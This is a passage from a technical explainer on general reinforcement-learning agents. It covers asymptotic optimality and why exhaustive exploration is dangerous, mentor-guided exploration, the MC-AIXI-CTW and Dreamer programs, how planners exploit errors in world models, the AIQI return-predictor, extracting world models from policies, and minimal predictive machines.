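One remedy is to require that the agent eventually act as well as possible in whatever world it inhabits. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two versions of this requirement, which is called asymptotic optimality. Both concern the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still available from its current history. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to shrink to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's running average shrink to zero with probability 1, which lets the agent explore forever, but less and less often. Leike also uses a version "in mean", which requires the expected gap to shrink to zero.

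Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, and Orseau refuted this in 2010. Leike's version of the proof uses a world where a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and the alternative leads through a stretch of zero reward. The stretch gets longer each time, until it fills nearly all of the agent's effective horizon. If the agent kept exploring, it would learn to expect almost no reward from each excursion. But it would also keep at least its prior weight on the true world, where the safe action is worth 1/2, so it would eventually prefer the safe action and stop exploring. A second world behaves identically until after the agent has stopped, then opens a path to a reward of 1. The agent never finds this path, so it stays 1/2 below the best value forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", and it arises under every prior over all computable worlds.

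Thompson sampling avoids this problem by following one randomly drawn model at a time. As described earlier, Leike proved that it is asymptotically optimal in mean. In the button example, each draw has a 0.3 probability of selecting the open model, which leads the agent to press C. After ten draws, the chance that it has tried C is about 97 percent. Pressing C lets the agent earn 1 per step instead of 0.4 if the open model is true, but loses it all future reward if the punishing model is true.

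Other agents explore in proportion to what they expect to learn. The information gain from an experience measures how far it shifts the posterior weights. If the history grows from $h$ to $h'$, the gain in bits is

$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h')\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

Pressing A has an information gain of zero. Pressing C gains 1.74 bits if it yields a reward and 0.51 bits if it doesn't. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so the expected gain is 0.88 bits, which is all of the agent's uncertainty about the two models.

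*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes two agents of this kind. BayesExp starts a burst of exploration whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon doesn't grow too fast. Inq explores at random, with a probability that rises with the expected information gain from bursts of various lengths, and it is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts by a fixed factor at each step. Both agents explore less as less information remains to be gained.

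This machinery is necessary because the worlds can vary so much. An agent that tries a random action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may never learn about an effect that appears only at ever rarer moments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) notes that no computable policy can satisfy the stronger guarantee across all computable worlds.

### Why trying everything is dangerous

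Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything over and over.

1. Suppose the agent meets a certain kind of situation without end but tries a certain course of action there only five times.
2. There is a computable world that matches the true one until the sixth try and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards.
3. The agent never makes the sixth try, so its history could be the same in both worlds. In the second world it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.
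4. The same argument works for any other number of tries, so the agent must repeat every computable course of action without limit.

If a course of action has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 1 in 23,000, and further tries push it towards zero. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world would normally have the means to destroy itself. They prove that, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Their result for weak optimality is slightly weaker, because it covers only opportunities that recur in at least some fixed share of steps.

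The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true world brings near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one would have no reason to look further. Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without this assumption. (They count Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, a question Leike had left open.)

The proof uses an untested model that predicts paradise after the agent's next try, whereas the dogmatic prior uses one that predicts disaster after the agent's next departure. No history can refute either model until it includes the action in question. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

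Asymptotic optimality does not discourage the fatal test, because an agent already in a trap meets the criterion. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* gives the extreme example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and still meets it. Aslanides concludes that we should take the criterion "with a grain of salt".

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to any state. Leike uses a weaker assumption, called recoverability, under which the value an agent loses by switching to the best policy late, instead of following it from the start, shrinks to zero over time. Given recoverability and some conditions on discounting, asymptotic optimality in mean ensures that the average reward lost per step also shrinks to zero. The assumption is reasonable for many games, but it excludes the accidents that matter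 most when an agent acts in the real world.

### Letting a mentor explore

A mentor can explore for the agent when there is much to learn, as in the episodic design by Cohen and colleagues. Cohen, Catt and Hutter extend the idea to Mentee, an agent that does not act in episodes. Mentee plans with the whole mixture and considers the information it would gain from mentoring periods of every length. Like the episodic agent, and under the same assumptions, it needs its mentor less and less and does at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

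In the button example, a mentor who sometimes presses C would show the agent that the punishing model is false, and the agent could then press C on its own. If the mentor only pressed A, the agent would learn nothing about C and would go on earning 0.4, which satisfies the guarantee because the mentor earns no more.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and with traps that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor, and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The test shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, but this mentor knew where all the traps were, and a human in an unfamiliar setting would lack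 that knowledge.

Mentee is also not guaranteed to be fully safe. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when it acts on its own it may generalise badly and end up in a disaster. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare the mentor to parents who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake might break an arm but not a neck.

### A fault in the planning or in the prior

One view is that the dogmatic prior shows only that bad assumptions lead to bad decisions. An agent that sees a 70 percent chance of ruin in pressing the button is right to refuse, and Leike and Hutter call the universal machine they used to build the prior unnatural. Genewein and colleagues say that the simplicity prior follows from first principles rather than being an arbitrary choice. On their account, AIXI's planning resolves the trade-off in acting under uncertainty "automatically, or rather, implicitly".

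Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example in which giving up on exploration looks sensible. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start and returning to action 0 if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops, even though it may miss rewards that begin at step 5,000.

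It is hard to blame the prior, because nobody has a satisfactory test for a good one. Markus Müller tried to identify natural universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution over machines he sought does not exist. A designer could instead require short interpreters between the chosen machine and a standard one, but Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine can meet that requirement. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, it can run the standard machine's programs with only 4 extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction grows with the description of the favoured policy, which is short for a policy such as "do nothing". The requirement also assumes that someone has already judged the standard machine to be natural.

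Orseau's theorem shows that a Bayesian planner fails to be asymptotically optimal, whatever its prior. This is weaker evidence against Bayesian planning than it looks, because a careful agent should fail that standard in a world with irreversible mistakes. There is also nothing wrong with how the agent learns. Leike points out that if some other policy explores enough, Bayesian updating on the resulting history can teach the agent to act optimally.

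The error is better attributed to the prior, though planning makes it permanent. Any agent must either press C or leave it alone, and the history contains no evidence about which is right. Thompson sampling makes that choice with an exploration rule, Mentee leaves it to a mentor, and AIXI relies on the prior. AIXI's choice is defensible only if its designer can justify the weights the prior gives to models that AIXI's actions will never test.

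## Programs that score models and plan with them

A program that runs on real hardware can't average over every computable world or search the whole look-ahead tree. Veness and colleagues wrote a program, MC-AIXI-CTW, that approximates both. It averages over a very large class of simple models using context-tree weighting (CTW), a data-compression method. It also samples possible futures at random instead of examining them all, which is the "Monte Carlo" (MC) in its name.

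### Averaging over suffix trees

The program first turns actions and percepts into bits. In one test, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. An action takes 2 bits, an observation takes 4 (one for each neighbouring cell, showing whether it is a wall) and a reward takes 5. The program shifts rewards so that none is negative, then writes them in binary.

Each model in the class is a prediction suffix tree, a rule that predicts the next bit from the last few. Veness and colleagues give an example with three cases: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 10, or the last two bits were 00. Each case has its own probability that the next bit is 1. After the sequence 1110, the second case applies, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.3.

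The program learns these probabilities by counting. If a case has come up before $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

After three zeros and a single one, for example, the estimated probability that the next bit is a one is 1.5/5, or 0.3. Adding a half to each count keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1, so one surprising bit can't reduce a model's weight to zero.

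The hard part is deciding how many past bits to use. If a tree can look back at most one bit, there are only two possible trees, one that ignores the last bit and one that uses it. There are 5 trees with two bits, 26 with three, and 458,330 with five. The program looks back between 32 and 96 bits, which gives far too many trees to update one by one.

Context-tree weighting avoids this by sharing the work. It keeps one large tree with a node for every possible recent sequence, or context, up to the maximum length. Each node $n$ stores the probability $P_{kt}(n)$ that the counting rule gave to all the bits that followed its context. The program then works upwards from the longest contexts and calculates

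$$P_w(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{kt}(n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1),$$

where $n0$ and $n1$ are the contexts that reach one bit further back. The first term covers the trees that stop at this context, and the second covers those that split it. At the longest contexts, $P_w$ is just $P_{kt}$. The value at the top of the tree is exactly the mixture's probability for the whole sequence, with more prior weight on smaller trees. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so a limit of 96 bits means 97 updates.

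Suppose the limit is one bit and the program has received a 1, followed by 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The tree that ignores the last bit counts four zeros and four ones, and the counting rule gives those eight bits a probability of 0.00107. The tree that uses the last bit counts four cases of 0 following 1 and four of 1 following 0, which gives the same bits a probability of 0.0748, 70 times as high. The two trees started with equal weight, so the odds are now 70 to 1 for the tree that uses the last bit. The mixture gives a probability of about 0.89 that the next bit is 0.

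The program includes actions in the contexts but never predicts or counts them. It therefore scores models only on percepts, given the actions, as the likelihood requires.

Each bit of the percept has its own mixture of trees. In the earlier example, a model that predicted observations slightly better could take nearly all the weight from a model that predicted reward perfectly. That can't happen here, because the weights of the trees for a reward bit depend only on how well they predicted that bit. The class contains every combination of observation trees and reward trees, so the best of each can get the most weight.

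The memory is short, though. A step in the cheese maze takes 11 bits, so 96 bits cover almost nine steps. A step in the largest test, a version of the video game Pacman, takes 26 bits, so 96 bits cover fewer than four steps.

### Sampling the future

The full look-ahead tree is too large to search even in small games. In the Pacman test, the bits for one action and one percept allow about 67 million combinations. The program instead simulates a number of futures, often 500, before each move. In each one it does the following.

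1. Starting from the present history, it picks an action, draws a percept from the mixture, and repeats this until it reaches a history that it hasn't stored yet.
2. It stores that history.
3. It continues with random actions, still drawing percepts from the mixture, until it reaches its planning limit of between 2 and 12 steps.
4. It adds the total reward to the running average for each history along the way.

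In the first step, the program picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward of the simulations that took action $a$ after history $h$. Dividing it by the number of steps left, $m$, times the range of possible rewards, $\beta-\alpha$, puts it on a common scale. $T$ counts simulations, and $C$ sets how much the program favours actions it has tried less often. After 100 simulations, an action tried 10 times gets a bonus of $0.68C$, and one tried 80 times gets $0.24C$. The search therefore concentrates on promising actions but never stops trying the others. With enough simulations, its estimates approach the values in the full tree.

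During each simulation, the program updates its mixture as if the imagined percepts had occurred, then reverses the updates. In principle, this lets it account for the value of information, as AIXI does. In practice, the benefit of learning usually comes after the planning limit, so Veness and colleagues also make the program act at random some of the time. In one test, the chance of a random action starts at 99 percent and falls to about 36 percent after 10,000 steps.

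### What the 2010 program could do

Veness and colleagues tested the program on eight small problems and on Pacman, using a workstation of the time. The table shows how much experience and search it needed to play near-optimally on the small problems. The scores are averages over 5,000 steps without random exploration.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per step |
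|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

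In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the optimal average score against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The optimal strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper in the next round, which averages 0.25.

In Tiger, a player chooses between two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. Finding the gold gives a reward of 10, and finding the tiger gives −100. Listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's location correctly 85 percent of the time. The best plan is to listen until one side leads by two reports and then open the other door. If the tiger is placed afresh each time, this plan averages about 1.08 per step. The program averaged 1.12, and the difference is well within the random variation expected over 5,000 steps.

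The search tree mattered most in Extended Tiger, where the player starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and has to stand up before opening a door. A simpler planner, which averaged random continuations of each first action and built no tree, scored −0.97 there with the same learned model. On the other seven problems it came within 0.05 of the full program, so most of these tests measured learning more than planning.

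In the Pacman test, the program senses only the nearby walls, whether food or a ghost is in its line of sight, and a rough smell of food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view. This may be because it remembered fewer than four steps, and every step in such a corridor looks the same.

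The program matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners in every comparison Veness and colleagues could make, but they thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound. A suffix tree treats each exact pattern of recent bits as a separate case, so it can't recognize that two slightly different pictures show the same room.

### Neural networks as world-models

Neural networks handle images much better because they can treat similar inputs similarly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) were the first to make this work at scale on pixels. They trained one network to compress each image and a second to forecast the compressed images, then trained a small controller on the forecasts instead of the real game.

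These programs usually have no posterior. Training adjusts the parameters of one network until it predicts the recorded observations and rewards well, and the program keeps only the final parameters. This is closer to following the most probable model than to planning with a mixture. Some programs train a few networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance. That helps, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

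Most such programs also do their planning in advance. MC-AIXI-CTW runs a new search before each move, while programs in the Dreamer series train a policy on sequences generated by their world-model and then follow it. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes experienced human players about 20 minutes. Every agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, without learning from recordings of human play. Several strong rival programs got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

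Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe the fourth version, Dreamer 4. It trains in three phases.

1. A network learns to predict video frames from earlier frames and actions. It needs only a small amount of video with the actions recorded and can learn the rest from plain video.
2. The program adds parts that predict rewards and imitate the recorded actions. It trains them to give high probability to the rewards and actions that followed each moment in the recordings.
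3. The program starts from recorded moments and lets the network imagine what comes next, while the policy chooses the actions. It adjusts the policy to collect more predicted reward.

The second phase scores reward by the logarithm of its probability, as a Bayesian agent would. The first phase instead adds noise to compressed frames, has the network restore them, and penalises the squared error. The program also rescales each part of the loss to a similar size. This deals with the imbalance that Ma and colleagues found in an earlier Dreamer, but the total is no longer the probability of the percepts.

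In the main test, Dreamer 4 had to learn from a fixed set of recordings how to obtain diamonds, without playing the game during training. Reaching a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, chosen from raw pixels. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it under these conditions, with a hundredth of the data used by VPT, an earlier program from OpenAI. Reaching diamonds at all is a weaker result than reaching them reliably, but it still shows that a policy trained only on a network's simulated experience can work in the real game over thousands of steps.

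### Small errors add up

A model that scores well on the past can still lead to bad plans. When an agent scores a model, it gives the model the true history before each prediction, but during planning the model has to continue from its own earlier predictions.

Suppose a robot moves exactly 1 metre per step, and its model predicts 1.01 metres. If the model is given the robot's true position before each step, its predictions are off by only a centimetre. Over 100 imagined steps, each starting from the previous prediction, the error grows to a metre, and the model may place the robot on the wrong side of a wall. It then has to predict from a situation that can't occur and that its training data doesn't cover.

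A model's mistakes can add up quickly over a long plan. For a rough estimate, suppose the model has a 1 percent chance of going off course at each step, and every reward it predicts after that is wrong. On average, it gets about 0.5 rewards wrong over 10 steps and about 37 wrong over 100 steps, so a plan 10 times as long has about 70 times as many errors. Real errors are often milder, since many cancel out or don't affect reward. Veness and colleagues' guarantee for their program also weakens with longer plans. Its bound on the squared error in a policy's predicted value grows with the cube of the planning limit, so looking twice as far ahead makes the bound eight times as loose.

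*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) directly compares the two ways of using a model. Its agents explore a grid of rooms for 512 steps and predict each room when they return to it. In one setting, the agent stores the true image of each room, and in the other, which the paper calls dreaming, it stores the model's predicted images. One method tested fits a longer history into the same amount of memory. This helped only the agents that stored true images, presumably because a longer history of predicted images adds more of the model's own errors, which are poor evidence about the rooms.

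Dreamer 4 limits the build-up of prediction errors in several ways. Hafner and colleagues found that the usual way of training such networks produced subtle errors that grew from frame to frame, so they had the network predict the clean frame directly. They also add slight noise to the past frames, which makes the network less sensitive to flaws in its own output. The policy doesn't need predictions of the whole future, because another part of the program estimates the reward that would come after the predicted sequence ends, though those estimates come from the same predictions and can be wrong too.

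### Planners find the mistakes

Prediction errors do more harm when a planner uses the predictions to choose a plan. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model's prediction is too high, so picking the plan with the highest prediction favours overrated plans as well as good ones.

Suppose there are 100 plans, each worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 0.89. Searching more plans raises the highest estimate, but the chosen plan is still worth 0.5. If one of the 100 plans is actually worth 0.6, the planner picks it only about 8 percent of the time, because random error usually gives some other plan a higher estimate.

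A Bayesian agent with a well-chosen prior would discount such estimates. If it knew that most plans are worth about 0.5, it would treat an estimate of 0.75 as mostly luck. A planner can't do this with a single network that outputs one number for each plan.

The problem is worse when the program trains a policy on the model. Each adjustment moves the policy towards situations where the model predicts high reward, including those where the prediction is wrong. A program that can act in the real world will try those situations, receive less reward than it expected and correct the model. Dreamer 4 can't do this while it learns from recordings. Instead, its training penalizes the policy for moving too far from the one it learned by imitation, which keeps it closer to situations that the recordings cover. The penalty also limits how much the policy can improve on the people who made the recordings.

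*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* defines a model's error by its effect on planning rather than by how well the model fits the data. A model that is slightly wrong everywhere can be safer to plan with than one that is excellent almost everywhere but greatly overestimates the reward from one plan. The second model can still have the higher likelihood score, because the score covers only what happened, and that plan may not have been tried.

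### Scoring hypotheses on returns

Another response is to stop predicting percepts. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI predicts its own return, meaning the discounted total of its rewards over the next $H$ steps:

$$(1-\gamma)\left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1}\right).$$

AIQI rounds the return down to one of $M$ levels. With a discount factor of 0.9, three steps and ten levels, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 0.181, which rounds down to 0.1.

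AIQI's hypotheses are return-predictors, which take the history and a possible next action and assign a probability to each level of return. AIQI weights them by Bayes' rule, as AIXI weights world-models, but scores them on how well they predicted past returns. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Because it doesn't predict sequences of percepts, it has no chain of predictions in which errors could build up.

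A return isn't known until $H$ steps have passed, so if the agent tried to score a prediction at every step, the latest returns would be missing. AIQI therefore keeps $N$ separate collections of return-predictors, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. Each collection predicts only every $N$th return, so the previous return in its series is complete when it predicts the next one.

Observations serve only as input, so predicting them can't outweigh predicting reward in the score. But this scoring loses a convenient property of world-models, which is that their predictions don't depend on the agent's policy. A return depends on the policy because it includes rewards from actions the agent hasn't chosen yet. A return-predictor is therefore a hypothesis about both the world and the agent.

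Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that, with probability 1, the value of its policy eventually stays within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value still available. AIXI has no such guarantee, and no deterministic policy can have one for every margin below 1/4. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, AIQI meets the theorem's conditions if it uses returns over 66 steps, 1,000 levels of return and 104 collections of predictors, and takes a random action once in 1,000 steps.

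The proof makes one large assumption, called a grain of truth, that the class of return-predictors contains the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. That policy depends on the predictions, which depend on the class, so the assumption is circular. Kim and Lee point to a known solution, but it uses a reflective oracle, which no ordinary computer has. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

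Like the other asymptotic guarantees, this one allows disasters. AIQI never stops taking some random actions, so it will eventually press a fatal button if it keeps getting the chance.

Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI can fail when it learns from someone else's actions. Their example uses a task that repeats in short rounds. The reward for a round is 1 if every action is action 1, 0 if the first action is 1 but a later one isn't, and a small amount, say 0.2, if the first action is anything else. Suppose the recorded player, after starting with action 1, finishes the sequence only 10 percent of the time. The average return in the records, before discounting, is then 0.1 for starting with action 1 and 0.2 for starting with anything else, so AIQI learns to avoid action 1. A planner with a good world-model would learn the rule from the same records and get a reward of 1 every round.

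Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. Both programs used context-tree weighting. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time because it did no search. This is good evidence that AIQI needs little computation, but not that it learns better, since MC-AIXI-CTW had only 40 to 200 simulations per move and can play these games optimally with far more. The tested version of AIQI also set $N$ equal to $H$, which the theorem's conditions exclude.

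### Whether a capable agent can do without a world-model

AIQI seems to show that an agent can act well without a world-model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues nearly the opposite. It proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can work out an accurate model of its environment from its policy alone.

Their agent takes a goal as input along with the history. A goal might be to reach one state and then another, or to complete either of two such sequences. A goal's depth, $n$, is the largest number of subgoals in any of its sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

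The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a certain door opens it. We could give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways, both of which involve pushing the door 100 times. In one, the door must open at most 60 times, and in the other, more than 60 times. If the agent must commit to one with its first action, a competent agent will choose the likelier one. Its choice shows whether the door opens more or less than about 60 percent of the time. Repeating this with other thresholds narrows the estimate.

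If the true probability of a transition is $P$, the error in the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent that handles goals of depth 51, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as possible has to handle goals of depth 101 for the same accuracy. The error can be larger relative to the probability when events are rare. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error limit at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability. A very capable agent might therefore have no useful estimate of a rare accident.

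The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the full state, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, the rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. These are strong assumptions, and the last one rules out traps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the result of its next action doesn't need a world-model, because even a perfect policy of that kind gives no information about the transition probabilities.

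They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's limit on the error didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The competence requirement may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

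Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem supports this if "model" means information that someone could extract from the policy. It doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan or stores it in a separate component like Dreamer's.

Read this way, the theorem doesn't conflict with Kim and Lee's result. AIQI pursues one goal, its own reward, and its guarantee covers only the situations it reaches. If the best policy is to press button A forever, AIQI can settle on A, apart from occasional random presses. Its behaviour then reveals little about button C, except that C seems no better than A. An agent that has to achieve whatever goal it is given can't settle on A in this way, because some of the goals will involve C.

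The extracted model also differs from AIXI's world-models because it leaves out reward. Richens and colleagues describe the environment only by its states and transitions, and they specify goals separately. An agent that meets all their conditions must encode what its actions do, but it may not correctly represent what causes its reward.

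## How much of the world a model has to simulate

The model that Richens and colleagues extract from a policy doesn't show how the agent makes its choices. Similarly, the likelihood of a program in AIXI's class depends only on the probabilities the program gives to percepts, so it doesn't show how the program calculates them. The program could simulate the world in detail, track only the features that affect percepts, or use some procedure that contains nothing recognisable as a world.

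### Three programs for a deck of cards

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, give the example of a robot that handles a deck of cards but sees only the colour of the top one. Suppose the deck has four cards, the ace and king of hearts and the ace and king of spades, and starts in a random order. The robot can shuffle the deck or move the top card to the back. After either action, it sees whether the top card is red or black.

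At least three kinds of program can predict these colours.

- A full simulation stores the order of the four cards and rearranges them as the robot does. There are 24 possible orders.
- A colour program stores only which positions are red and which are black. There are six possible colour orders.
- A table has 11 numbered rows. Each row gives the probability of red after each action and the number of the row to use next. Nothing in it refers to cards.

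Suppose the robot shuffles and sees red, then moves the top card three times and sees black, black and red. In the full simulation, 4 of the 24 orders produce these colours. In the colour program, 1 of the 6 does. The table multiplies 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1. Each program gives this history a probability of 1/6. They agree on every other history too, so we can't tell from the likelihood what a program simulates.

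Strictly, these are three programs for a single world-model, because a world-model is only an assignment of probabilities to percepts. In the version of AIXI's mixture that adds up programs, the shortest contributes most. The shortest program may well be the most detailed. A deck of 52 cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ orders, but a program that shuffles a list of 52 cards is hardly longer than one that shuffles four. Written out in full, the table for that deck would need more than 500 trillion rows. The simplicity prior counts the bits in the program and ignores the memory and time it uses when it runs, so it can favour a simulation full of detail that never reaches the robot's camera. (A prior can also charge for memory, as one design discussed below does.)

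The choice of program doesn't affect an ideal agent's predictions, but it matters to anyone who pays for the computing or wants to inspect the model. It also determines whether the simulation includes people who reason.

The available actions also help determine which details affect percepts. Suppose a third button brings the ace of hearts to the top of the deck, and the colours are now black, red, black, red. If the ace is the second card, pressing the button produces the order red, black, black, red. If the ace is the fourth card, it produces red, black, red, black. Later colours depend on which red card is the ace, and the colour program doesn't store that. If the robot has never pressed the button, the colour program fits its history exactly as well as the full simulation does.

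### Merging states

Rosas and colleagues want cheaper simulated worlds in which designers can test an AI agent before releasing it. The title refers to the old thought experiment of a brain in a vat, wired to a computer that supplies its sensations. Since an agent meets the world only through actions and percepts, a machine that gets every percept probability right is indistinguishable from the full world, however clever the agent is. (Rosas and colleagues use "world model" for such a machine, with its hidden states, and "interface" for the probabilities it generates. The word "machine" avoids a clash here.)

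Merging states that behave alike, a method known as bisimulation, can make a machine smaller.

1. After each action, both give the same probability to every percept.
2. After each action and percept, both have the same probability of moving to each merged group of states.

In the four-card deck, this merges the 24 card orders into the six colour orders. The second condition prevents merging orders that look the same now but lead to different colours later. For example, red-red-black-black and red-black-red-black both have a red card on top now, but they lead to different colours when the robot moves that card.

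Merging preserves every percept probability, but it doesn't always produce the smallest machine. In one game, each box holds two envelopes, A and B. Each envelope contains a dollar or nothing, and a label on the box shows which. The player opens one envelope, keeps what is inside and gets another box at random. There are four kinds of box: empty, A only, B only and both. No two kinds behave alike, so no states can be merged, and no ordinary machine with fewer than four states gives the right probabilities.

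The four kinds of box are still partly redundant. For either envelope, the chance of finding a dollar in a "both" box equals the chance for "A only" plus the chance for "B only" minus the chance for "empty" (1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for envelope A, and 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 for envelope B). A machine that allows negative weights can therefore represent the "both" box as a combination of the other three kinds, so it needs only three states.

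These weights, which may be negative but still add up to one, are called quasi-probabilities. Rosas and colleagues show that efficient algorithms can always reduce a finite machine that uses them to the smallest possible size. They know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest ordinary machine.

The drawback is that nobody can interpret the hidden states. The three-state machine represents a "both" box as "A only" with weight 1, "B only" with weight 1 and "empty" with weight −1. Because one weight is negative, nobody can draw a box at random with those weights. The machine can still generate percepts, because the probabilities it calculates for them are never negative, but it doesn't generate them from a sequence of possible boxes. Rosas and colleagues emphasise this trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

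### The smallest machine an agent could run as it goes

The hidden state of a small machine may also contain information the agent lacks. The colour program, for example, stores the colours of cards the robot hasn't seen yet. We can build a machine whose state depends only on the past by grouping histories. We put two histories in the same group if they lead to the same predictions for every possible series of later actions, and treat each group as a state. Rosas and colleagues call the result the ε-transducer and prove it is the smallest machine of this kind.

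For the four-card deck, the ε-transducer is the 11-row table. One row applies before the first percept, and two apply when the robot knows only the colour of the top card. Two more apply when it has seen one red and one black card in succession but doesn't know the order of the other two. The remaining six apply when it knows the whole colour order.

| Machine | States | Can the robot work out the state from its history? |
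|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 24 | No |
| Colour program | 6 | Only after seeing enough cards |
| ε-transducer | 11 | Always |

Another theorem that Rosas and colleagues cite implies that no machine for this deck can have fewer states than the colour program. The ε-transducer needs more because it has to represent stages of partial knowledge.

Rosas and colleagues say that the only relevant information for their robot is how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. These counts are enough to predict the next card on the first pass through the deck. On the second pass the cards return in the same order, so the robot also needs to remember that order.

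The ε-transducer is unique apart from the names of its states. Any machine that predicts perfectly and whose state depends only on the past becomes the ε-transducer once states that make the same predictions are merged. One agent might explain the colours by cards and another by counters in a bag, but if both predict perfectly and make no unnecessary distinctions, their states correspond one to one. The ε-transducer is therefore the most an agent could learn through its percepts, which can't show whether there are really cards.

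A designer may also want to run a machine backwards from a bad outcome to find out what led to it. (Retrodiction for scoring, by contrast, always runs forwards through the history.) Rosas and colleagues prove that a machine can run backwards only if its earlier state, given the later state and the action in between, doesn't depend on any other action. Moving the top card to the back meets this condition, since moving the card to the top again undoes it. A shuffle can break it. If the deck began in a known order, its order just before a shuffle depends on how many cards the robot had moved, which can't be inferred from the shuffled deck. An investigator can still use Bayes' rule and the full record to infer earlier states, but those inferences may not form a machine that generates the same percepts.

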